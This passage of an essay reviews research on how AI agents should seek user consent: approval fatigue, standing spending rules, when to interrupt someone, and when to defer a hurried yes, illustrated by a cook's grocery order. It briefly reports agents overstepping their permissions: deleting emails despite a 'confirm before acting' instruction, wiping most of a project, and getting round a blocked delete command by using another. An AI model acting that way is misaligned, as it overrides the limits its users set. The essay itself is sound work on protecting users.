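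A cook in the EU who noticed the membership the next morning could cancel it without giving a reason. An American cook could probably cancel during the free trial too, since the law on online subscriptions requires the shop to offer a simple way to stop the charges. If either cook noticed only after the first 12.99 charge, they would probably have to argue about how clearly the agent had explained the price. A recording of the agent's question would be more useful for that than one of the "yeah".

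## Repeated requests and permission given in advance

A recording of the agent's question would not show how many similar questions the cook had answered before. If the agent has asked about a substitution every week for a year, and "yeah" has always been good enough, the cook has little reason to listen closely this time. They may recognise the form of the request (some items, a price, "OK?") and answer without noticing that it now includes a membership.

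Psychologists call the fading of a response to something familiar *habituation*. For AI agents the usual term is *approval fatigue*, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Each extra request adds a yes to the record but can make people less likely to understand the next request before they approve it. In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, a company that asks more often may collect more effective consent but fewer autonomous authorisations.

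### Consent dialogs and app permissions

The problem is older than AI agents. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed different versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were less likely to agree when the wording was polite or the button made clear that they had a choice. This was probably because software licences had taught people to accept anything that looked like a licence without reading it.

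Phone apps had similar trouble. *How to Ask For Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues) describes platforms that asked for permission at installation and others that asked while the app was running. According to *Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants* (Malkin, Wagner and Egelman, 2022), studies of requests at installation found that only 17 per cent of users paid attention. Phones then largely switched to asking when an app first tried to use the data. That helped, but people who had approved the first use sometimes wanted to refuse a later one, and the phone no longer asked them.

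### What people do when an AI agent asks

Most of the 2026 research concerns coding agents, which write software and often ask before they change a file or run a command.

In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) questioned 16 people before testing a new permission system on them. Thirteen said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read the prompts carefully. The sample is small, and the thirteen may include people who do this only occasionally, because "sometimes" was a possible answer.

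Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something". Another worried about permissions at first, but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 20.6 per cent approved them by default, and 33.6 per cent had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their own care, so the last figure may be too low. Still, 76.6 per cent of respondents said they checked more closely when a request involved writing or deleting files or gaining extra privileges.

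The largest study of behaviour, rather than self-report, is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

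Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers had no files of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. Testers who clicked through quickly may also have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, so repetition may not explain the whole drop. Asking less often would help, but testers missed about five dangerous commands in six even early in a session, so people would probably still miss most of them.

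Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a plan gives people more to disagree with, but they do show that the same people still say no when a request describes what the agent is going to do overall.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, some of which described security flaws that had not yet done any harm. Inadequate review by the user was a contributing cause in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. The reports show how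 approval can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because people tend to publish their worst experiences and nobody counted the sessions in which automatic approval did no damage.

### From screens to speech

All of this evidence comes from screens, including the study closest to a voice agent, by Malkin and colleagues. In that study, 23 pairs of people talked about cooking dinner, planning a weekend and going on holiday while a researcher played an always-listening assistant. Each permission request appeared on a screen with a bell sound, and the participants answered aloud. They generally cared more about avoiding interruptions than about controlling exactly what the assistant heard. But each session lasted only five or ten minutes, which is too short for a habit to form, and the requests were about sharing speech with apps, not spending money.

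The findings would apply to a voice agent only if it asked for permission often. The testers who did worst had seen at least 50 prompts in one session, while a household might hear two or three grocery questions a week. The questions would also have to sound alike, and nearly all of them would have to be safe to approve quickly. These conditions seem likely to hold for an agent that handles shopping, messages and bookings all day, and less likely for one that only orders groceries. People could also bring the habit of agreeing quickly from other systems, as they did when they treated a privacy dialog like a software licence.

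Speech might make the problem worse, because a listener can't skip to the number that has changed and may cut off a familiar request with a "yes" before the agent reaches the price. It might also help, if people notice an unfamiliar phrase in a sentence they have heard many times. Researchers could test this by having people approve their weekly groceries aloud for two months, then adding a charge they didn't ask for. If habituation matters, these people should catch the charge less often than people who hear it in their first week.

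### Deciding at a calm moment

The main alternative to asking every time is *standing permission*, a rule set in advance that lets an agent take a class of actions. The cook could write one before starting to cook, with the terms on a screen and no distractions. The agent would then have fewer questions to ask while the cook is at the stove.

A *spending limit* is the simplest kind of rule. A limit of 100 dollars an order would allow the 84-dollar bill. It needs a monthly limit alongside it, because an agent could place five orders in a week and stay under 100 dollars each time. It would also allow the pasta order with the membership, because the membership costs nothing for 30 days and the total is still 84 dollars. To block that order, the limit would have to count what a purchase could cost later.

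A list of *allowed recipients* limits who may receive the cook's money or information. It would block an order from an unknown shop, but the membership comes from the same shop as the groceries, so it passes this test too.

The cook therefore needs a rule with an exception, such as "order my groceries, but don't start a membership". Describing the exception by its effect is safer than naming it. Zhong and colleagues found that coding agents forbidden to use one delete command could remove the same file with another. Similarly, a rule against "memberships" might miss a "delivery pass", but a rule against anything that can charge the card after this order would cover both.

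Someone also has to make sure the agent follows the rule. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recalls a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting her emails. Separate software can enforce a rule more reliably. ConLeash, the system built by Li and colleagues, translates a rule written in ordinary English into a form a program can check, then blocks any action that breaks it. Their 16 participants wrote 48 rules, and ConLeash enforced 45. The other three were too vague, like "don't touch my photos".

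### Do people's own rules protect them?

Yan tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for its tasks, and the other seven went further, for example by buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that a model had flagged. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

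| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests per person |
|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 59.6% | 18 |
| The person, when a model flagged the action | 53.9% | 10 |
| The person's own rules | 39.6% | 10.9 |

The people who wrote rules were the least protected. The difference between them and the people who approved everything remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference between them and the second group did not.

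The rules themselves did little harm, since only 15 unrequested actions went ahead automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to decide about those actions as they came up, which they had been trying to avoid. They approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about, or 67 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the group asked about every action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already been careful, but the experiment can't show that, partly because this group saw only the actions that their own "ask" rules covered.

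The few "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions, as intended, but also stopped 11 necessary ones. Every action in the private information category went beyond the task, so "never" would not have blocked anything necessary there, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

Nobody in this study stood to lose money, and the categories were very broad. "Spend money" covered both the airport ride the user wanted and the lounge pass they didn't, so "ask" was a reasonable choice. Yan suggests narrower rules based on recipient, cost or purpose.

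People seem willing to use narrow rules if they don't have to invent them. Li and colleagues compared ordinary prompts with ConLeash, which offers ready-made permissions of different sizes, such as letting the agent search one folder but not the whole computer. Participants chose "Always Allow" in 13.3 per cent of their decisions with the ordinary prompts and 46.3 per cent with ConLeash. Choosing it gave the agent less freedom in ConLeash, which asked again as soon as the agent went outside the chosen limits, while the ordinary version let the agent use a tool in any way. The ConLeash permissions also covered 41.9 per cent of the agent's actions, so ConLeash interrupted people less. The comparison shows that people readily accept limited permissions, but it doesn't show that they picked the right limits.

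### Showing consequences instead of commands

No set of rules will cover everything, so the agent will still sometimes have to ask for permission. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied what those requests should contain. In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Later the agent asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, but the agent has put the raw invoices in it.

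Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which would have broken the user's instructions. They saw one of four designs.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
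| The same facts, with the overall consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but after adjustment the difference between the last two designs was small enough to be due to chance. The better designs took at least twice as long as the short description, even for people who were reading with nothing else to do.

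A voice agent can state the consequence of an action, even though it can't read out a log. The rewritten question includes the consequence for the cook, "12.99 a month, until you cancel", whereas "I'll start the delivery membership" describes only what the software will do. The agent could also repeat the original instruction ("You only asked for groceries"), which takes about two seconds.

Zhong and colleagues go further and remove many of the requests. Their file system holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen and accepted the results. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted people less. A rough equivalent in grocery shopping is a basket that the customer can edit until the shop packs it. The method doesn't work for irreversible actions, such as leaking a password, so the system still asks before an agent opens sensitive files.

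### Permission for circumstances nobody foresaw

The weakness of standing permission is that people give it before they know the circumstances in which the agent will use it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), a review of 59 papers and 21 deployed agent systems, argues that users can't specify every permission before a task begins because new steps emerge along the way. A cook who allows substitutions in January, for example, doesn't know that a guest with a nut allergy is coming in March. If the agent then swaps the pesto, it relies on a decision that, however well informed at the time, didn't account for the guest. If the agent asked first, even a distracted cook might hear the word "pesto" and think of the allergy.

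This is a strong objection to broad permissions, which people often grant. According to Anthropic, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule letting it run certain commands without asking, and many of those rules in practice allowed almost any command. Wang and colleagues add that "Always Allow" keeps widening what an agent can do, and that these systems offer no systematic way to narrow it again. Zhong and colleagues describe a user who turned off protection against deletion so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

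Narrowing the scope of the permission answers much of the objection, because fewer changes in circumstances can then make it unsuitable. If the agent may only swap one brand for another of the same product, for at most two dollars more, very little that happens between January and March will matter. Allergies still will, so the rule should exclude any product with a new allergen. A narrow rule is also easier to understand. A cook who agrees to "another brand of tinned tomatoes" knows roughly what that includes, unlike one who agrees to "whatever the shop suggests".

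An expiry date ends permissions that people have forgotten about. If the permission to delete duplicates had ended with that job, the agent would have had to ask again before touching the rest of the project. On the expiry date, the permission should lapse unless the cook renews it. If silence renewed it, it would work just like the free trial. Not every system can set expiry dates. ConLeash, for example, can't yet express a rule such as "allow for today".

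Periodic review catches rules that are still in force but no longer suit the person. The simulated assistant in Malkin and colleagues' study had a review mode, which listed the decisions it had made automatically and let people change them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 research proposals with five commercial agents and found that the commercial agents let users change their rules over time, while most of the proposals left this out. People can also come to approve reviews out of habit. If the agent asks "Shall I keep your rules?" every month, the person will probably say "yeah" each time. An on-screen list of what the agent did, such as three substitutions that added 2.40 to the bill, gives the cook something to check.

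An agent shouldn't turn repeated approvals into a rule without the person's confirmation. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a stable preference. Yan proposes that the agent suggest a narrow rule after several similar approvals and let the person confirm it. That seems reasonable as long as the suggestion doesn't arrive while the person is busy with another task, such as cooking.

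### A standing rule for the pasta order

The cook could write the following rule in the agent's app:

1. When I ask for groceries from this shop, you may charge my saved card up to 100 dollars an order and 400 dollars a month.
2. If an item is out of stock, you may replace it with another brand of the same product. It must cost no more than two dollars extra and contain no allergens that the original didn't. List every replacement on the receipt.
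3. Don't agree to anything that could charge me after this order, even if it is free today. If my delivery slot depends on it, book the next slot that doesn't. If there isn't one, leave the order in the basket. Tell me either way.
4. This permission ends on 31 March unless I renew it.

Before saving it, the app could show how the rule would apply to a few examples, as Yan recommends. The pasta order would come out like this:

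| Part of the order | What the agent does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Shop-brand tomatoes | Accepts them | They are the same product, within the price and allergen limits |
| The 84-dollar total | Pays it | It is under 100 dollars and within the monthly limit |
| The delivery membership | Refuses it | It would charge the card after the free month |

The agent now has nothing to ask while the cook is at the stove. It orders the groceries for delivery tomorrow and says, "Your groceries are coming tomorrow, because today's slot needed a membership." If the cook doesn't hear this over the tap, they will wonder where the groceries are, but they won't be paying 12.99 a month for a membership.

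The drawback of the third clause is that a cook who badly needed the groceries today might have preferred to join. The cook could change "Don't agree" to "Ask me first", but Yan's participants chose that option most of the time and then approved two thirds of the things they hadn't requested. If the cook does want to be asked, the agent should at least wait until they have put down the pot.

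## Finding a moment when the person can decide

If a standing rule doesn't settle a question, the agent needs to know when the cook is free to consider it. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied the broader question of when a computer should interrupt someone. They usually measure how much the interruption harms the person's current task, how annoying it is, or how ready the person is to respond. The harm includes *resumption lag*, the extra time it takes to get back into the task.

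None of these measures reflects the quality of the person's decision. If the cook says "yeah" at once, doesn't mind being asked and goes straight back to the pasta, the interruption counts as a success by all of them, even if the cook has just signed up for a membership they didn't want.

### Pauses between tasks

A common recommendation is to interrupt at a *breakpoint*, which ADAPT Centre's *Be Proactive! The Future of Voice Assistants?* describes as a natural pause, such as the end of one part of a task. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2020) review the earlier evidence in *Hello There! Is Now a Good Time to Talk?*. Good moments to interrupt desktop users came when they switched tasks. Mobile users received messages more favourably while changing activity, such as from sitting to walking, than at random times.

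The way a computer interrupts also affects how well people perform. *Is Now A Good Time?* (Semmens, Martelaro and colleagues, 2019) describes work by McFarlane on four methods: the computer could interrupt immediately, signal that it needed the person's attention, assess their workload first, or wait for a scheduled time. People did best on both their main task and the interrupting one when the computer signalled first or took their workload into account.

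Cooking has plenty of breakpoints, but many are short. A cook who has just drained the pasta may have only a few seconds before the sauce needs stirring, and the rewritten membership question takes more than thirteen seconds. Koh, Lee and colleagues, who studied language lessons on smart speakers, point out that little is known about good moments for conversations longer than a minute.

### When people at home say they can talk

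Cha and colleagues put a purpose-built smart speaker in 20 shared dormitory rooms for a week. About every 20 minutes it asked the two residents, "Is now a good time to talk?" They answered yes or no and said what they were doing. The researchers had told them to imagine a service that needed a decision and several turns of conversation, such as choosing household supplies to reorder. The 40 residents gave 3,500 usable answers, of which 53 per cent were yes.

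| What the resident was doing | Share of answers that were yes |
|---|---|
| Coming back from outside the building | 98% |
| Using the internet or a phone | 92% |
| Resting | 85% |
| Doing chores | 85% |
| Watching videos | 72% |
| Eating | 60% |
| Leaving the building | 37% |
| Playing video games | 36% |
| Working or studying | 21% |
| Sleeping | 4% |

The speaker also had a camera that took a photo every three seconds. If enough had changed since the last photo, the speaker asked the question early. Residents who were moving from one activity to another said yes 82 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent when the speaker asked at random. But the researchers identified these transitions afterwards, with the help of the residents' own descriptions. Across all the questions triggered by movement, residents said yes only 60 per cent of the time. The camera also reacted to people on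 their way out, who said yes 35 per cent of the time, and to people shifting in their chairs.

The residents shared kitchens elsewhere in the building, so the study has no data on cooking. Chores may be the closest activity, but a boiling pot can't wait the way folding laundry can. The residents also only imagined the decision, so their answers show when they felt ready to talk but not how well they would have chosen.

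### When drivers say they are free

Semmens and colleagues used a recording to ask 63 drivers on a 16-mile route, "Is now a good time?" every 30 to 120 seconds. The drivers gave 2,734 answers, imagining each time that the car was offering them information that wasn't urgent. They preferred the car to speak when they were stopped or driving straight at a steady speed, and disliked it when they were manoeuvring or had lost the route. A car can detect most of these conditions from its own controls and navigation system.

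Kim, Choi and colleagues (2019) argue in *Predicting Opportune Moments for In-vehicle Proactive Speech Services* that drivers' judgements of their own availability are unsafe to rely on because drivers tend to overestimate their abilities. They tested 29 drivers on real roads. The car asked whether the driver was willing to do a short listening task. Drivers who agreed heard seven digits and had to repeat each one, either straight away or after hearing one or two more. Kim and colleagues counted a moment as good only if the driver steered as well as usual, got every digit right and didn't find the task too difficult.

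By that test, 939 of 1,388 moments were good, or 68 per cent. A model using data from the car and the surrounding traffic predicted which moments were good with a score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect. That score is modest, given that more than two thirds of the moments were good.

This is a better test than asking drivers for their opinion, because they had to get something right. But like the pilots' read-backs, it measures listening and short-term memory, not whether a driver could weigh a decision.

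### Does better timing lead to better answers?

At least one experiment has measured the quality of people's answers. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026), 32 people answered multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. Electrodes on two fingers measured skin conductance, which rises with arousal, and the computer tracked mouse movements. When these signals suggested that someone was struggling, the system offered an explanation written by a language model. It also adjusted itself after each question, for example by offering help more readily if the person had just answered wrongly without it.

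This approach raised the share of correct answers from 41 to 62 per cent. Timing may not explain the whole improvement, because the adjustments also changed how often the system offered help. The method would be hard to copy in a shopping agent, since the system learned from whether each answer was correct, and a decision to join a delivery membership has no known correct answer. The closest substitute might be whether the cook later cancels the membership.

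Liu and colleagues also wrongly cite an earlier study, *ComPeer* (2024), as finding that timing accounted for 40 per cent of the variance in whether people accepted help. *ComPeer* does not report this figure and did not test how timing affected acceptance. It describes a chatbot that sends supportive messages to stressed students. Twelve students used it for a week while another twelve used a version that only replied to them, and then all 24 used the full version for a second week.

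In the study, if a student didn't answer a message, the chatbot held back any others for three hours. But when busy students wrote back to ask for fewer messages, the chatbot could keep sending messages, because it treated any reply as a sign that the student was available.

### Estimating how busy someone is

An agent could use several kinds of evidence to estimate a person's *cognitive load*, the mental effort they are making. Each can mislead it.

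| Cue | What it may suggest | Why it may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze and pupil size | The person is thinking hard | The same eye movements mean different things in different tasks |
| Movement around a room | The person has finished something | They may be on their way out |
| Steering, speed and route | The driver is in the middle of a manoeuvre | A driver on a straight road may be busy with something else |
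| Background sound | The person can't hear well or is talking to someone | A quiet person may be concentrating |
| A slow reply | The person is occupied | They may be considering the question carefully |
| A flat or hurried tone | The person is tired or rushed | They may always sound like that |

The last two cues need no extra equipment, but the agent gets them only after it has interrupted the person. It also has to act on them, and the voice systems in Mangla's tests often failed to do so even when they recognised how the caller sounded.

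Researchers are particularly interested in gaze because smart glasses sit close to the eyes. *GazeMind* (2026), by researchers at Meta, Northwestern University and the company HarmonEyes, uses recordings of 152 people wearing eye-tracking research glasses. The participants solved written puzzles, played a card game and listened for repeated letters. Every 15 to 30 seconds, they said how much mental load they felt.

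The system makes a table summarising five seconds of eye data, including pupil size, blinks and how long the eyes rest on one spot. It gives the table to a language model, along with rules for interpreting the task, a profile of the wearer and three similar examples from other people. The researchers tested the system on 46 people whose recordings they had set aside, and it chose correctly between low, moderate and high load 62.7 per cent of the time. Other methods scored between 33 and 40 per cent, which is little or no better than guessing.

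That is a clear advance, but an agent relying on it would still misjudge the load more than one time in three. Each new wearer needs a calibration session first. The system also needs information about what the person is doing, because frequent eye movements went with low load during reading and high load during the card game, and it has no rules for cooking. Most people can't use it yet. *From Seeing to Acting* (Zhang, Chen and Liu, 2026) lists gaze tracking as a feature of glasses for developers and researchers.

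This test also used the wearers' own ratings as the correct answers. When the task was hard, they rated their load as high only 45 per cent of the time. Different people doing tasks of the same difficulty agreed about 61 per cent of the time, so *GazeMind*'s score may be close to the best possible with such ratings. Even a perfect score would show only that the system could predict how busy people say they are.

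In *Sensible Agent*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) focus on how the agent asks. Their headset prototype uses cameras and other sensors to choose what to suggest and whether to present it as sound or on the display. The user can answer with a nod or a hand gesture. A cook next to a running tap, for example, might see a price they couldn't hear. In a test with ten people, the prototype took less effort to use than a voice assistant, and participants preferred it.

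The test did not examine whether participants made good choices. Saving effort is helpful when the agent suggests a song, but it is a doubtful benefit when the agent asks for money. A nod takes even less thought than "yeah" and can be just as ambiguous.

### Ready to talk or easy to persuade?

An agent that learns when people say yes may be learning when they are easiest to influence. One resident in Cha and colleagues' study explained a "yes" by saying that they had just bought some food and felt good while eating it. That is a good time for a chat, but the same mood could also make someone easier to sell to.

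Some systems learn from whether users accept their suggestions. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to choose when a computer assistant should offer help. The training data can label a moment as good because the user accepted a suggestion then. This is reasonable for offers to help with a document, because people mostly accept such help when it is useful. But a shop that sells memberships profits from every acceptance, including those that customers regret.

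Being ready to talk doesn't have to make someone compliant. The dormitory residents were agreeing only to a conversation, and a person with time for a conversation also has time to say no. The objection is therefore a reason not to choose moments by how often people accept, but it isn't a reason to stop choosing them with care. A good moment should make people better at telling the offers they want from the ones they don't.

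Researchers could test this by asking people in advance which offers they would want, then making equal numbers of wanted and unwanted offers at different times. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| When the agent asks | Wanted offers accepted | Unwanted offers accepted | All offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the person is cooking | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| After dinner | 80% | 10% | 45% |

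An agent trained on acceptance would learn to ask during cooking, whereas one trained to help people decide would wait until after dinner, when they turn down far more of the offers they don't want and miss only a few that they do want. None of the timing studies described here tested this, although Hossain and colleagues did something similar with written permission requests.

### Watching people to see if they are free

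Sensing attention is itself intrusive. *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that continuously senses the wearer's surroundings through glasses and a phone. It uses sound, movement and location, and adds video when it needs more detail. In a user study, 85 per cent of 20 participants were satisfied and willing to use it in daily life, but this doesn't show that they understood what it recorded. Survey respondents in *May I Interrupt?* were also mostly positive about smart speakers that start conversations, but raised concerns about privacy.

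An agent that monitors someone's pupils and skin conductance needs consent for that too, because these measurements may reveal more about the person than their shopping list does. Asking for consent to check whether someone is in a state to consent isn't circular as long as they can first decide about the monitoring on a screen at a quiet moment, and can refuse it without losing the agent. A guest in the kitchen, however, has had no chance to make that decision.

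Simpler cues avoid much of the problem. Cha and colleagues' speaker blurred its photos and saved only the outlines of what had changed. An agent that set the cook's pasta timer can estimate when the pot will come off the stove without using a camera.

The agent can also ask, "Is now a good time?" This takes about two seconds, but it is still an interruption. An early version of the dormitory speaker startled people until the researchers added a soft chime. If the agent asks too often, people may start answering out of habit, as they do with permission prompts. A "no" is a good reason to wait, but a "yes" shows only that the person thinks they can talk. Overconfidence can be fatal on the road, so the car's data should be able to overrule a driver's "yes".

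If the person is cooking, it is probably enough for the agent to ask when to talk, as long as it says what the conversation is about and how long it will take. For example, it could say, "I have a question about a monthly charge. It takes fifteen seconds. Now, or after dinner?" The cook can then decide whether the sauce can wait, since they know its state much better than the agent does.

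## When an agent should wait rather than accept a hurried yes

The cook may choose "now" over "after dinner" and go on stirring the sauce. The agent asks about the membership and hears a quick "join". The right person has said the word the agent asked for, but the agent has some reason to doubt that the cook took in the price. It could start the membership anyway or put the decision off. If it waits, today's delivery slot may go to somebody else, and the cook will have to listen to the question again.

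### When to act without asking

Latif and colleagues have worked out when an agent should act on a command at once and when it should check with the user, which is a simpler question.

Suppose the agent puts the probability that an authorised user intended the action at *p*. A right action brings the user a gain, *G*. A wrong one costs *C*, which grows as the action becomes harder to undo. Answering a question costs the user some effort, *κ* (kappa). If the agent acts at once, the user can expect to gain

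*pG* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

If the agent asks, and the answer removes all doubt, the agent then does the right thing and the user gains

*G* − *κ*.

Acting at once is at least as good as asking when (1 − *p*)(*G* + *C*) ≤ *κ*. In words, the chance of a mistake, multiplied by everything a mistake would lose, must be no greater than the bother of a question. So the agent should act without asking only if

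*p* ≥ 1 − *κ*/(*G* + *C*).

With *G* = 1 and *κ* = 0.3, the burden a question puts on the user is 30 per cent of the value of a right action. The threshold is then 0.85 for an action that is easy to reverse (*C* = 1) and about 0.97 for one that is hard to reverse (*C* = 10). An agent that is 90 per cent sure of a command can read out the weather without asking, but it should check before placing an order.

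In one of the paper's examples, someone talks over a customer who is giving the house number for a parcel. The agent is 90 per cent sure that the customer was speaking to it and 85 per cent sure who was speaking, but only 55 per cent sure of the number. The product, *p*, is about 0.42, so the agent should ask, "fifteen or fifty?"

In the pasta order, the cook never requested a membership, so *p* is close to zero and the agent has to ask, but the formula does not specify when it should do so.

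### When the answer may be wrong

The formula assumes that asking settles the matter. Latif and colleagues relax this assumption, since users can mishear a question, answer it vaguely or walk away. In their extended version, a question succeeds with probability *q*, and if it fails the agent stays silent. Asking is then worth

*qG* − (1 − *q*)*M* − *κ*,

where *M* is the cost of doing nothing about a genuine request. If *q* is 0.7 and *M* is zero, asking is worth 0.4. The thresholds for acting without asking fall to 0.70 and about 0.95, because a question that often fails is less useful.

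A failed question does little harm in this version, since the worst outcome is that nothing happens. A distracted person can cause more harm by wrongly saying yes, because the agent then acts on that answer. The rest of this calculation covers that case. The calculation is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from the article.

If a wrong answer leads to a wrong action, asking is worth

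*qG* − (1 − *q*)*C* − *κ*.

For the membership, *C* = 10 and *q* is still 0.7, which gives −2.6. Asking the same question here does more harm than good, though it was worth asking in the earlier case and the answer is just as unreliable in both.

Now suppose the agent could ask later, when the answer would be right with a higher probability, *r*, and that waiting costs *D*. The effort of answering is the same either way, so it cancels out. Waiting improves the expected result by (*r* − *q*)(*G* + *C*) and costs *D*, so the agent should wait when

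(*r* − *q*)(*G* + *C*) > *D*.

Suppose the cook's answer would be right 70 per cent of the time at the stove and 95 per cent after dinner, and the penalty for waiting is 0.8. For the membership, the left side is 0.25 × 11 = 2.75, which is more than 0.8, so the agent should wait. For the substituted tomatoes, with *C* = 1, it is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which is less than 0.8, so the agent should ask now.

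| Decision | Value of asking now | Value of asking later |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution (*C* = 1) | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Membership (*C* = 10) | −2.60 | −0.65 |

Both values for the membership are negative. If the agent could book tomorrow's slot without the membership and leave the cook less than 0.65 worse off, that would be better than asking at either time. The waiting rule compares only two times for asking, so it can't identify cases where not asking is best.

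These numbers would be hard to estimate in practice. The studies of busy listeners measured neither *q* nor *r*, so both are guesses. The gain, the cost and the delay also have to be measured in the same unit, although one may be money and another annoyance. A shop that profits from memberships has a reason to set *C* low. The rule treats every wrong answer alike, but a wrong no usually does much less harm than a wrong yes, because a cook who says "tomorrow" by mistake can still join later.

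The two conclusions don't depend on precise figures, though. The agent should wait to ask about the membership if the later answer would be at least about seven percentage points more reliable. It should not wait on the substitution, because even a perfect later answer would be worth only 0.6.

Latif and colleagues expect designers to be able to describe many consequences only in words such as "hard to undo", so their decision software sorts risks into low, medium and high. A waiting rule could work the same way. The agent would ask later if the action is hard to undo, the person is busy and a delay would do little harm.

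Their software can already wait, but only for more speech, in case the speaker corrects a word. It keeps listening as long as the likely improvement in the decision outweighs the delay, which is the same comparison on a scale of seconds. When two decisions have equal support, the software chooses silence first, then asking, then waiting, then acting. That order makes sense if a question can't do harm, but a question put to a distracted person can, so in that case the agent should prefer waiting to asking.

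### Between yes and no

An agent that doubts a yes has several options besides obeying or ignoring it. For example, it can order the groceries now and put off the membership.

| Option | In the pasta order | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the offer | Ask the shop to keep the slot until the cook has put the pot down | The shop may refuse, or use the hold to hurry the cook |
| Take only the part that is easy to undo | Book the groceries for tomorrow and leave out the membership | The shop may have tied the parts together |
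| Send a written summary | Send the price, the renewal date and how to cancel | The cook may never read it |
| Allow time to undo | Wait an hour before starting the membership, and cancel it if the cook objects | The cook may not know there is anything to undo |
| Ask again later | Repeat the question after dinner | The agent may nag, or the cook may never answer |

An agent can take the reversible part only if it knows which part that is. In *Build the Undo First*, Safahi (2026) ranks actions by how easily they can be undone, from renaming a file to messaging every contact. In between are purchases that a customer can return for a limited time, bookings with a cancellation fee, and payments that people can dispute but not easily recover. Safahi, who spent much of his career in the payments industry, complains that many agents have no record of where an action falls in this ranking. His essay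 is an opinion piece, but Salerno and colleagues drew a similar recommendation from their interviews and survey, that permission systems should make reversibility clearer.

An agent should not start a free trial on a doubtful yes just because the cook can cancel at any time in the first 30 days. A cook who was too distracted to give a clear yes may not notice the membership either, and so is less likely to cancel it. If one cook in five didn't notice the membership and paid for a year, the average cost across all cooks would be about 31 dollars each. An agent should therefore judge whether a choice is reversible by what the person is likely to do, as well as by what the terms allow.

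The options also differ if the cook does nothing. The membership starts when an undo period ends, but not if the agent asks again later and gets no reply. An undo period suits things the person probably wants, such as sending a message they have just dictated. The period needs to be long enough to use, and the few seconds email services allow for unsending a message wouldn't help someone with wet hands. For a charge nobody requested, the agent should ask later and treat silence as a no.

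The agent also has to interpret a "no". Salerno and colleagues advise designers to let people refuse a single action without rejecting the whole approach. A cook who says "no" to the membership probably still wants the groceries, and one who says "not now" may be happy to hear about the membership later. If the agent treats either answer as cancelling everything, the cook will learn to say yes just to get the groceries.

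Splitting up a decision means asking more questions, which people may find tiresome. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points along the way rather than all at once at the end. That is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't show that people answer the extra questions well.

### A burst pipe, a deadline and a driver

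Waiting looks easy to defend when the only thing at stake is a grocery slot, so it is worth testing on harder cases.

Suppose a pipe bursts under the sink. The agent says, "A plumber can come in twenty minutes for 180 dollars, and a repair plan is 15 a month. Shall I book both?" The cook, who is holding a towel around the pipe, shouts "yes". Every minute of delay damages more of the floor, so *D* is large, and the cook plainly wants a plumber even though the yes was hurried. The agent should therefore book the plumber. The repair plan isn't urgent and can wait until the water is off. Similarly, if someone shouts for an ambulance, the agent should call one and let the dispatcher ask the questions.

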